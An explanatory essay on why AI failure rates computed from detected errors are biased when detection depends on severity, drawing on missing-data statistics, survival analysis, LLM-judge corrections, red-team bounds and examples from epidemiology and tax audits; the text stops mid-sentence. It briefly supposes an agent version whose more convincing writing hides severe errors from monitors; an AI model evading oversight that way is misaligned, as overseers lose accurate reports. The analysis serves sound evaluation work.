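# Failure rates when the chance of detecting an error depends on its severity

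## What does it mean for undetected errors to differ from detected ones?

A failure rate is the number of errors divided by the number of runs or uses in which an error could have occurred. Developers, buyers and regulators rely on failure rates to decide whether an AI system is fit for a task and whether a new version improves on the old one. The count usually includes only detected errors, such as those that a user complained about, a reviewer noticed, an automated monitor flagged or a member of the public reported to an incident database. All of these means of detection miss some errors, so the measured rate is too low, ignoring false alarms.

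If undetected errors resemble detected ones, a failure rate that counts only detected errors is too low, but those errors are at least a fair sample of all errors. If the undetected errors tend to be more severe, the rate underestimates severe errors the most. Statisticians have studied problems like this since the 1970s as missing data problems, and their terms define the difference between the two cases precisely.

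### A log with blanks

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and keeps a log of 10,000 runs. Each row contains the task type (coding or drafting letters), the full transcript, and a flag column where a reviewer who finds an error enters "mild" or "severe". In this section, severity means potential harm, the damage an error could do if nobody caught it. Actual harm would be an awkward measure because people often find an error through the harm it has already caused.

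Most rows have a blank in the flag column. A blank can mean that the run had no error, or that it had one and either nobody checked the run or the checker missed it. Dividing the number of flags by 10,000 to get the failure rate assumes that every blank is a run without an error.

The true failure rate $r_s$ is the number of errors of severity $s$ per run, detected or not. The detection probability $d_s$ is the chance that a detector finds an error of severity $s$ and that it is logged as an error. The company can compute the detected failure rate, which is the number of recorded errors of severity $s$ per run and has an expected value of $r_s d_s$. Suppose the 10,000 runs contain 300 mild errors and 100 severe ones. Then $r_{mild}$ is 3% and $r_{severe}$ is 1%, though the company knows neither figure.

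Undetected errors differ from detected ones in their mix of severities when $d_s$, the chance of detecting an error of severity $s$, varies with $s$. The two groups have the same mix if $d_s$ is the same at every severity. If $d_s$ falls as severity rises, severe errors make up a larger share of the undetected group than of the detected group.

### Rubin's three categories

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused some data to go missing. Until then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that data went missing completely at random. The classification that grew out of Rubin's answer sorts missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. In the company's log, severity is missing for every error without a flag, so the classification depends on what determines whether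 each of the 400 errors gets flagged.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of being missing is unrelated to any data, seen or unseen. Suppose a reviewer checks every run and catches every error, but a database fault then deletes half of the flags at random. $d_s$ is then 50% for both mild and severe errors, and the log contains about 150 mild errors and 50 severe ones. The total is half the true number, but the three-to-one ratio of mild to severe errors is correct.

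Data are called missing at random (MAR), a confusing name, when the chance of being missing depends only on recorded data. Suppose the company sends a random 80% of coding runs and 20% of drafting runs to the reviewer, who again catches everything. The coding runs contain 200 mild errors and 20 severe ones, and the drafting runs contain 100 mild and 80 severe. The log will then contain about 180 mild errors and 32 severe ones. Overall, $d_{mild}$ is 60% and $d_{severe}$ is only 32%, because severe errors are concentrated in the drafting runs, which the reviewer seldom sees. Within each task type, however, severity does not affect the chance of detection. An analyst can therefore divide the coding flags by 0.8 and the drafting flags by 0.2 to recover a total of about 400 errors, with the right proportions of mild and severe.

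Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of being missing depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. Suppose the reviewer reads every run but catches 60% of mild errors and 32% of severe ones whatever the task, perhaps because the severe ones read plausibly. The expected totals are again 180 mild and 32 severe errors caught, but this time the task type is of little use for correcting them. Even an analyst who somehow knew the share of errors flagged in each task type, and divided the flagged counts by it, would estimate about 65 severe errors instead of 100. Correcting the estimate requires the severity of the undetected errors, which is not recorded.

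The distinction between MAR and MNAR gets so much attention because Rubin proved that likelihood-based and Bayesian methods can ignore the missingness process if the data are MAR and the parameters of that process are "distinct" from those under study. Distinct here means, roughly, that knowing how detection works would not narrow down how often errors occur. If the data are MNAR, that guarantee no longer holds, and the analyst normally needs to account for how errors are detected.

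Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention "missing completely at random" (MCAR), and that later writers have used "missing at random" (MAR) in two senses. "Realised" MAR concerns only the pattern of missing values that occurred, while "everywhere" MAR covers every pattern that could have occurred. They recount a dispute between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a data set with no missing values. Heitjan called the data MAR, but Diggle disagreed because the chance of observing a value depended on the value. Diggle's reading is the useful one for failure rates, because reviewers who happen to catch every severe error one month may miss some the next.

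MNAR is a leftover category. According to *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), neither Seaman and colleagues nor a later paper by the statistician Roderick Little seems to define it explicitly; they understand it as "not MAR". The label therefore doesn't indicate whether severe or mild errors are missed more often. A log can be MNAR if reviewers catch nearly all severe errors and few mild ones, or if they do the reverse.

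Unlike the textbook cases, a log of flags also omits every "no error" verdict, because an error-free run cannot receive an error flag. The results in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assume that a complete record is possible whatever the underlying values are. A complete record is impossible for error-free runs in the company's log. This is why the database fault left the company with half the true rate, even though it was MCAR with respect to error severity. If the reviewer had also recorded every clean run, and the fault had deleted those records at the same rate, the company could have divided the surviving errors by all surviving verdicts to get the correct 4%.

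### When recorded features can stand in for severity

When detection depends on severity, the severity data are normally missing not at random (MNAR), because nobody knows the severity of an undetected error. Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, use the term "self-censoring" for a variable that influences whether it is itself missing. They add that the assumption of no self-censoring is untestable in many cases.

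Whether data are MAR or MNAR can depend on which variables the analysis includes, though, because Mathur and colleagues define both terms relative to a chosen set of variables. The data from the sampled coding and drafting runs are MAR when the analysis includes task type, but without it an analyst would see only that severe errors are flagged less often than mild ones, and the data would be MNAR.

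Recorded features can also help by predicting severity itself. Suppose the log shows whether the agent had permission to make payments. If every error in runs with that permission were severe, and every error in runs without it were mild, severity would not vary within either group, so detection could not depend on anything missing from the log. The data would be MAR even if reviewers were very bad at spotting severe errors. Real features predict severity less well. Some errors in the payment runs will be minor and others severe, and if reviewers miss the severe ones more often, missingness within those runs is still MNAR. The more steeply detection varies with the remaining differences in severity, the better the prediction has to be.

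The prediction is also hard to learn. The company needs errors of known severity to find out which features go with severe errors, and it has only the errors it detected. If reviewers never catch a certain kind of severe error, such as a wrong figure in an otherwise routine letter, those errors can't inform the prediction, and the company will keep treating such runs as low-risk.

Mathur and colleagues show that adding a variable, even one with no gaps, can make data MNAR that would otherwise have been MAR. Including every available column, as some methodologists recommend, can therefore introduce bias. In their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, including income wrongly pulled the estimated effects towards zero. In the log, the time each support ticket stayed open might cause a similar problem. Hard tasks and overworked reviewers both keep tickets open longer. Hard tasks also produce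 more severe errors, and overworked reviewers miss more errors. Among tickets that stayed open equally long, the easy tasks will tend to be the ones with overworked reviewers, so severity and detection become linked within that group even if they were unrelated in the log as a whole. If some set of the available variables would make the data MAR, the paper recommends including the fully recorded variables that causally affect either the quantity of interest or its chance of being missing. That rules out ticket time but plausibly keeps task type and payment permission.

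### Missing labels, absent records and late discoveries

Every undetected error still has a row in the company's log. The run's task type is recorded, and only the label is missing. Someone can reopen the transcript and check it. Rubin's categories of missing data were designed for this situation.

A public incident list contains no information about errors that nobody noticed or reported, not even how many there are. Statisticians call this truncation. *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* (2022), a work on insurance statistics, describes truncated data as data for which both the number and the values of measurements outside the recorded range are unknown. Its example is an industry-wide database that collects only losses above a set threshold, so the small losses are missing. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives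 an example from equipment records, a fleet of power transformers monitored from 1980 onward. Transformers that failed before 1980 are absent, which tends to make the fleet look more durable than it was.

Both examples have a sharp cut-off, but an AI incident list usually has none, because the chance that an incident is listed changes gradually with its severity, its publicity and the reporter's patience. Even a complete list would give only a count of incidents, so calculating $r_s$ would also require the number of uses from another source.

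Censoring, by contrast, leaves a case in the data but with its value only partly known. It applies to errors that are found late. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in a tax calculation in March, the company closes its log in June, and an accountant finds the mistake in October. In June, the time from the run to the discovery could be known only to exceed three months. Nobody knew then that the run contained an error, so the censored quantity is, strictly, the time until somebody flags the run, which never happens for a sound run. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that truncation determines which observations are available, while censoring reduces the information that one can extract from them.

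The description that applies depends on the data set, so one error can fit all of them. In June, the tax mistake was a missing label in the company's log and a censored time in any study of how long errors stay hidden, and it did not appear in a public database.

Writers often use the phrase "informative censoring" for all of this, but strictly it concerns event times. *Survival Analysis Part IV* gives the example of a cancer trial in which a patient stops attending. That patient may well have been ill, and so more likely to relapse early than those who stayed. The same pattern would appear in an AI log if monitoring ended whenever a customer cancelled, and customers cancelled because hidden errors had begun to hurt them. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund and Qi, 2025) calls censoring "dependent" if it remains tied to the event after accounting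 for the recorded covariates. This is the closest parallel to MNAR for event times.

Other usage is looser and sometimes contradictory. *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout* treats "MNAR", "informative" and "nonignorable" as synonyms. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) defines informative censoring within a model that assumes censoring times are independent of failure times, so the cancer patient's censoring would not count as informative. Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019), in *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process*, looked for a single definition of an "informative" process and found only ad hoc ones.

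This is partly excusable, because in each situation the absence of a detected error may itself be evidence about the error. The theories also overlap. According to *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022), the usual assumption that censoring is independent given the covariates is equivalent to "coarsening at random", a condition from the missing-data literature. The practical options still differ considerably. An investigator can reopen a stored run or wait for a late discovery, but must look outside an incident list to learn about cases that never entered it.

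## How far off is a failure rate computed from detected errors?

In this section, severity again means potential harm. The expected detected failure rate at severity $s$ is $r_s d_s$, so the true rate $r_s$ is $1/d_s$ times as high. It is twice the detected rate if detectors find half of the errors, and fifty times the detected rate if they find one in fifty. This is the only bias for a single severity, as long as nobody records errors that did not happen. The bias is harder to see when someone adds up errors of different severities or compares two systems.

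### A million runs

In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent completes 1,000,000 runs and makes 10,000 minor errors, 1,000 serious ones and 100 severe ones, with no more than one error in any run. The chance of detection is 0.5 for minor errors, 0.2 for serious ones and 0.02 for severe ones. (Detection can also rise with severity, but then most undetected errors are minor.) A minor error counts as 1 unit of harm, a serious one as 10 and a severe one as 1,000.

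| Severity | True errors | $d_s$ | Expected in log | True harm | Harm in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Serious | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Severe | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 11,100 | 0.47 | 5,202 | 120,000 | 9,000 |

The overall failure rate in the log is 0.52%, but the true rate is 1.11%, about 2.1 times as high. That factor mostly reflects minor errors, which make up 90% of all errors. For severe errors, the true rate is 50 times the logged rate. Logged errors of all severities account for only 7.5% of the total harm.

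An analyst who learned that the detectors find 47% of all errors might divide every count by 0.47. The total would be right, but the estimate for severe errors would be 4.3 instead of 100, still 23 times too low. The estimate for minor errors would be slightly too high, at about 10,700.

### Average severity and the share of harm

Let $S$ be the severity of an error picked at random from all errors, detected or not, measured in units of harm. The error enters the log with probability $d(S)$, so the log over-represents severities with a high detection probability. The mean severity of detected errors is

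$$E[S \mid \text{detected}] = \frac{E[S\,d(S)]}{E[d(S)]}.$$

Subtracting the true mean $E[S]$ gives the bias:

$$E[S \mid \text{detected}] - E[S] = \frac{E[S\,d(S)] - E[S]\,E[d(S)]}{E[d(S)]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, d(S))}{E[d(S)]}.$$

If detection does not vary with severity, the covariance is zero and the log gives the correct mean severity, however few errors it contains. In the example, the true mean is 10.8 units, the covariance is −4.26 and the average detection probability is 0.469. Dividing the covariance by that probability gives a bias of −9.1, so the mean severity of the logged errors is only 1.7 units.

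The share of total harm in the log is $E[S\,d(S)] / E[S]$, which is the detection probability averaged over units of harm instead of over errors. The logged errors are 47% of all errors, and their average severity is 16% of the average for all errors, so the log contains 7.5% of the harm. This share depends on the severity weights, and would be 24% if a severe error counted as 100 units and under 3% if it counted as 10,000. The 50-fold understatement of severe errors does not depend on the weights.

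Survey statisticians use an equivalent formula, which Meng published in 2018. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies it to polls for the 2024 US presidential election, where people who did not respond play the part of undetected errors. The error of a sample mean is

$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity. In the million-run example, $\rho$ is only about −0.09. Most people would dismiss a correlation that small, yet it reduces the mean severity from 10.8 to 1.7, because a few severe errors account for most of the harm and $\sigma$ is therefore large, at 94.

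A random sample of errors would have a correlation much closer to zero, typically within about 0.01 for a population of 11,100. Meng also expresses the accuracy of a biased sample as the size of an equally accurate random sample, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains. By that measure, the 5,202 errors in the log estimate mean severity about as accurately as 107 randomly chosen ones. Ten times as many runs would not help, since the correlation and the fraction detected would stay the same. The estimate would vary less, but around the same wrong value, so we would be more confident in a wrong answer, which Meng calls the "Big Data Paradox."

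### Dividing by the detection probability

If the company knew $d_s$ for each severity, it could divide each count by it and recover 10,000, 1,000 and 100 errors on average. False alarms complicate this. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, also works for language models that grade the outputs of other models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for a failure rate:

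$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - a}{d - a},$$

where $d$ is the chance of flagging a run with an error and $a$ is the chance of flagging a run without one. With no false alarms, it reduces to division by $d$.

False alarms can make a failure rate look right by accident. If the detectors in the example also flagged 0.5% of the sound runs as minor errors, the log would contain about 10,100 flags, close to the true total of 11,100, but still only two of the 100 severe errors. When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber missed errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw verdicts overstate the failure rate whenever the true rate is below 25%. The claim that detected rates are too low therefore applies to logs whose flags someone has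 confirmed.

Lee and colleagues also show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the test data differ from the human-labelled data used to measure the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that this holds if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. A judge that spots minor errors more easily than severe ones breaks that condition, because its overall chance of detecting an error changes with the mix of minor and severe errors.

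Dividing by $d_{severe}$ also magnifies chance variation in the count. The expected number of severe errors in the log is two, but the actual number could easily be zero or four, and each one adds 50 to the corrected estimate. Even if the company knew that $d_{severe}$ was exactly 0.02, a count of two would give a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 360 severe errors. If $d_{severe}$ were 0.01 instead, the same count would give an estimate of 200.

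Hefley, Tyre and colleagues (2013), in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*, simulated this trade-off for wildlife sightings. Observers detected an average of 6% of animal groups, and the groups they saw averaged 4.5 animals, compared with 5.2 for all groups. Larger groups were easier to see in any given habitat, but they tended to live where detection was poor. The true effect of habitat on the number of groups was 1 on the model's scale, but the unweighted sightings gave an average estimate of about 0.35. Weighting each sighting by the inverse of its estimated detection probability raised the average to 0.99 but tripled the variance. In the smaller samples, Hefley and colleagues also had to treat every detection probability below 0.01 as 0.01, so that no sighting counted for more than 100. The sightings contained no information about detection, so the probabilities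 had to come from a separate sample that included undetected groups.

The same arithmetic applies to limits on failure rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect judge reports. If there are no false alarms, the true limit is multiplied by $d_s$. A company that tolerates 10 severe errors per million runs and detects 2% of them should set its limit for detected severe errors at 0.2 per million, so even one detected severe error in a million runs exceeds the limit.

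### When the log contains no severe errors

With an expected count of two, the million-run log would contain no severe errors about 14% of the time. The usual way to interpret a count of zero is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If errors occur independently at rate $r$ and detection is perfect, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. It falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence.

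If detectors find only a fraction $d_s$ of the errors, the chance of seeing none is $(1 - r_s d_s)^n$, and the bound becomes

$$r_s \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,d_s}.$$

If a million runs produce no detected severe errors, the usual rule gives an upper bound of 3 severe errors per million, but the true rate in the example is 100 per million. Correcting for $d_{severe} = 0.02$ raises the bound to 150 per million. If the company knew only that $d_{severe}$ was at least 0.001, the bound would be 3,000 per million. If $d_{severe}$ might be zero, a log with no detected severe errors is compatible with any rate of severe errors, however many runs it covers.

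Medical researchers have long known that a zero count depends on how hard somebody looked. When a study makes a claim such as "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The bound $3/n$ accounts only for the number of patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance tells companies not to estimate how frequent a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports. For some effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, companies instead apply the rule of three to the earlier trials in which nobody observed the effect. That can overstate the frequency of a very rare effect.

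In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. Kaur stresses that this bound applies to the rate as measured by the scoring rule in use. If the scorer recognised only one in ten harmful outputs, the bound on the true rate would be 5.7%.

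Kaur also calculates how often a harmful model would pass. A model that produces harmful output once per 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts. If the scorer recognises only one in ten harmful outputs, the chance rises to 95%. Both calculations treat the prompts as independent, but evaluators often write many prompts from one template, which makes a clean result even more likely. Kaur recommends trying the test on a model known to have the harmful capability, to see how often the test reveals it. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

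### Comparing systems and detectors

Some developers accept that their failure rates are too low but still use them to compare versions, on the assumption that the bias cancels out. For errors of one severity, the expected ratio between the detected rates of systems A and B is

$$\frac{r_A d_A}{r_B d_B}.$$

When two versions of an agent are compared by their detected errors, the detection probabilities cancel only if they are equal. Suppose a new version makes 200 severe errors per million runs instead of 100, but writes more convincingly, so that $d_{severe}$ falls from 0.02 to 0.005. The expected number of severe errors in the log falls from two to one per million runs, so the rate of severe errors appears to have halved when it has actually doubled.

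Comparing two versions by their total detected errors can mislead even if the probability of detecting an error of each severity stays the same. Suppose the new version makes 5,000 minor errors, 1,000 serious ones and 300 severe ones, and the detectors work as before. The log will contain about 2,700 errors instead of 5,200, so the failure rate computed from it will almost halve, although the total harm has risen from 120,000 units to 315,000.

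Better detection can make an unchanged system look worse. If the company raised every detection probability by two percentage points, the log would contain 4% more minor errors and twice as many severe ones. Rates of severe errors are therefore especially hard to compare over time.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, studied a measure of hospital quality based on blood clots in the veins. Hospitals with higher quality scores took preventive measures more often, yet their clot rates were higher after adjustment for patients' risk. Hospitals that scanned more for clots also recorded more of them, with 5.0 per 1,000 discharges in the hospitals that scanned least and 13.5 in those that scanned most, according to MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care*. Similarly, among patients with severe brain injuries, *Timing of pharmacological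 thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports clots in 5.5% where doctors scanned only when they had a clinical reason, 15.1% where they scanned everybody on day seven, and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week. Each of the last two figures comes from a single group of patients, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

Scanning more patients may find more clots without finding more of the dangerous ones. In 16 studies of critically ill Covid patients, the share of patients who had a CT scan accounted for 69% of the variation in recorded lung clots, according to *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*. For clots outside the smallest branches of the lung arteries, it accounted for 14%, which could easily be chance. Sixteen studies are too few to rule out an effect on the larger clots, but the pattern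 suggests that doctors find most of those even without extra scanning. Comparing only larger clots would therefore be fairer, whereas comparing only severe errors in the million-run example would be the least reliable option, because detectors usually miss them.

Fiedler found that two language models acting as judges reversed the ranking of two others. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. They scored Gemma too low, so false alarms (right answers marked wrong) must have contributed. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same judge error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points. Using separate error rates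 for each model removed the confident wrong answer but made the confidence intervals too wide to be useful.

### When recorded errors decide where people look

The chance of detecting an error can also depend on earlier detections. A company may review a customer's runs more closely after finding an error in one of them, and will then find more errors there. Sharvit and Mandel (2026) modelled this process for medical records in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*. Their main example is prostate cancer, where men with a known family history are more likely to have a screening test.

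In each period of Sharvit and Mandel's simulation, a person may have an event, such as an illness that warrants diagnosis. The probability of an event can depend on how recently the last one occurred, while the chance of detecting it depends on how recently the last one was *recorded*. There are no false alarms. A missed event leaves the person in a group with a less recent recorded history, which usually gets less attention. Sharvit and Mandel calculated the long-run results for five groups, from people with an event in the latest period to people with none in the past four, and compared the risk in the first group with the risk in the last.

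They tried four patterns of detection, each with an average detection probability of 35% across the five groups. The table gives the results for rare events, first when history does not affect the true risk and then when a recent event triples it.

| Pattern | Detection, recent history | Detection, no history | Observed ratio if true ratio is 1 | Observed ratio if true ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
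| Uniform | 35% | 35% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Weak differences | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Moderate differences | 65% | 13% | 5.0 | 14.4 |
| Strong differences | 85% | 5% | 17.0 | 48.7 |

When the true risks are equal, the observed ratio equals the ratio of the detection probabilities, so detection probabilities of 85% and 5% produce an apparent 17-fold risk. Uniform detection has a smaller, opposite effect, reducing a true ratio of 3 to 2.9, because the group with no recorded history includes people whose earlier events went undetected. The reduction is larger when events are more frequent, and a true ratio of 1.55 then appears as 1.25.

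Watching people with a known history more closely also detects fewer events overall in this model. With rare events and equal risks, the uniform pattern detects 35% of events, but the strong pattern detects only about 5%, because nearly everyone is in the group with no recorded history. An AI company could make the same mistake if it used its error log to decide where its reviewers look. In the million-run log, 96% of the entries are minor errors, so the reviewers would mostly look where minor errors had occurred.

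Sharvit and Mandel chose the detection patterns to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real screening data. For prostate cancer, they did use published figures to estimate the true risk ratio from an observed one. An earlier study had found that men who reported the disease in a father or brother had 2.3 times the risk of other men. If doctors detect 52% of cases in men with a known family history and 38% in other men, the true ratio is about 1.7, with a range of 1.2 to 2.5. The detection figures are rough because they come from rates of screening tests in different populations, and the range does not include that uncertainty.

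## Are severe errors easier or harder to detect?

The million-run example assumed that detectors find half of all minor errors but only 2% of severe ones. The same mathematics applies when severe errors are easier to detect, which is common because people often notice a disaster but overlook a slip. Which pattern holds depends on the type of failure, and the best evidence comes from fields such as epidemiology and tax enforcement, which have counted failures for much longer than AI developers have. In this section, severity means actual harm unless stated otherwise, because records seldom show the harm that could have happened.

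### Failures that attract attention

Severe errors are easier to detect when the damage is visible, a victim complains, or someone is required to investigate the damage. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will probably call within the hour and an engineer will go through the logs. If it misspells the customer's name in a letter, the customer may say nothing.

Epidemiologists encounter this pattern early in an outbreak, when they estimate the case-fatality risk, the probability that somebody with the disease dies of it. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues explain in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (2015) that outbreak databases typically contain people who were ill enough to seek care, enter hospital or die. Many mild cases are never recorded, so the estimated risk is too high. Counting only laboratory-confirmed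 cases can increase this bias if doctors mostly test the sickest patients.

Suppose a virus infects 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 become severely ill and 100 of those die, so the true fatality risk is 1%. If the authorities record 80% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, their database will contain 1,700 cases and about 80 deaths. The fatality risk calculated from these records is 4.7%, almost five times the true risk.

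Delays in reporting deaths have the opposite effect. Lipsitch and colleagues describe an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, with three weeks between reporting a case and reporting that patient's death. The deaths lag one and a half doublings behind the cases, so the estimated risk is too low by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. In the invented outbreak, this would reduce the estimate from 4.7% to about 1.7%, which is closer to the truth only because the two biases partly cancel. Early estimates of the risk of death in the 2009 flu pandemic ranged from less than that of seasonal flu to about 1%, roughly half that of the 1918 pandemic. Lipsitch and colleagues attribute much of this range to different judgements about which bias mattered more. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* warns of the same two biases, and *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus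 disease 2019* adds that many early Covid estimates had already corrected for the delay.

A plausible reason for mild cases to go uncounted does not prove that many did. For example, some researchers suspected that the recorded death rate for H5N1 bird flu was high because mild infections were missed, but according to Lipsitch and colleagues, later work refuted this.

Police crash reports are a more recent example. No US state's crash database has a field for pregnancy, though officers sometimes mention it in their written account when it affects what they do at the scene, such as calling an ambulance. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a classification model to search the accounts of five million Texas crashes from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that about 5,500 mention a pregnant person involved in the crash. In each year, the accounts mentioned only 2.6% to 3.1% of the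 number of pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics. Human readers found almost no mistakes in the model's classifications, so most of the gap comes from what officers did not write down. The expected number is rough, because it leaves out pregnancies that did not end in a live birth and assumes that pregnant women crash as often as other women their age.

Officers recorded an injury for 73% of the drivers they noted as pregnant and 20% of a comparison group of female drivers. After adjustment for other features of the crash, an injured driver had 21.7 times the odds of being recorded as pregnant. This suggests that the undocumented pregnancies are mostly in minor crashes, but it does not measure the detection probability directly, because nobody knows which of the other drivers were pregnant. Some of the association may also arise because officers are quicker to record a possible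 injury when a driver says she is pregnant.

A study of drunk driving that Rafe and Das cite used hospital blood tests to identify drivers over the legal limit. The police had noted alcohol for 72% of these drivers, and did so more often in severe crashes.

In the pregnancy study, however, the driver's injury is a poor guide to fetal harm, which matters most. Rafe and Das cite earlier research in which the pregnant occupant was not seriously injured in 83% of crashes that led to a fetal death. Officers also write their accounts at the scene or soon after, so they cannot include a pregnancy loss that a doctor diagnoses days later. The chance of detection may therefore rise much more steeply with harm to the mother than with harm to the fetus. An AI company could have the same problem if its monitors detect only software crashes and error messages, while its worst failures are wrong answers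 that produce neither.

The study also shows how much a conclusion can depend on whether severe cases are easier or harder to detect. The pregnant drivers in the accounts had 1.62 times the odds of being in a serious or fatal crash. As with two versions of an AI agent, this observed ratio is roughly the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the detection probabilities. If officers are twice as likely to mention a driver's pregnancy when the crash is serious, the true ratio is about 0.8, and pregnancy would be associated with less serious crashes. Rafe and Das tried 81 combinations of detection probabilities and obtained ratios from 0.03 to 88, so they draw no conclusion about whether pregnancy is associated with crash severity.

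### Failures that escape attention

Tax evasion provides the clearest evidence that more severe errors are less likely to be detected. The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of taxpayers so that its estimates do not depend on which returns looked suspicious, but auditors can still miss evasion in the returns they examine.

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1%. Auditors found that people in most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, but that those in the top 0.01% had failed to report only 0.6%. These figures would show that the richest Americans are the most honest only if the audits found almost all evasion or were equally deficient for all taxpayers. UNC Tax Center's *New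 research suggests IRS underestimates tax evasion by wealthiest filers* describes that assumption as embedded in the traditional approach.

Guyton and colleagues tested it against other records:

| What the evidence concerns | Random audits of individuals | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tax evaded by the top 0.01% (by reported income) | Under 0.05% of tax owed | At least 1.2%, from targeted audits |
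| Unreported income from partnerships and S corporations | About 5% | About 20% for S corporations, from random audits of the businesses |
| Foreign accounts of 98 people who later joined a disclosure programme | Fewer than 5 people flagged | All 98 later came forward |

The IRS carried out targeted audits on only 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and the 1.2% figure is a minimum because it is calculated as if the other 83% evaded nothing. The group of 98 people is small, and anyone a random audit had already caught would be unlikely to join the programme later. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than would be expected from the random audits.

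The auditors missed this evasion partly because they rarely examined the accounts of partnerships and S corporations, private companies whose profits are taxable as their owners' income. Such companies provide less than 5% of income for the bottom 90% of taxpayers and about 45% at the very top. Before tax year 2009, the random audits also did not specifically check whether people had declared their foreign accounts. The auditors followed the standard methods of the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed. They thoroughly examined income from businesses that people ran in their own name, and found that 37% of it was unreported.

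Concealment also played a part. Among 178 prosecutions for offshore evasion, at least 78% involved a shell company, trust or similar structure between the owner and the money. Guyton and colleagues explain this with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect. Paying $50,000 makes sense for somebody hiding $5 million of income, but not $5,000. The IRS also audits high earners more often, which gives them more reason to pay. Checking the most serious cases more often can therefore lead to better concealment, at least where somebody benefits from hiding them. A similar pattern can arise with ordinary mistakes, which nobody is trying to hide. If developers fix every error they notice, the errors that remain will tend to be those that look right.

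Correcting for the missed evasion changes total unreported income much less than it changes the top 1%'s share of it. Under three sets of assumptions, the total rises by 11% to 29%, while the top 1%'s share rises from 11% to between 20% and 44%. In the 2021 version of the paper, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues estimated that unreported income was 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution and over 20% in the top 1%, including 6 percentage points of sophisticated evasion that had gone undetected. The exact figures are uncertain, and the study ranks people by income rather than by how much they evaded. Guyton and colleagues stress that the problem lay in the audit procedures of those years and is not necessarily a limit of random audits.

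For corporate fraud, researchers know more about how much goes undetected than about which frauds do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, took advantage of the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the scandal at its client Enron in 2001. About a fifth of large public US companies had used Andersen. They suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for the next scandal. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the scandal, when nobody expected this scrutiny. If Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies, and the scrutiny exposed every case, then

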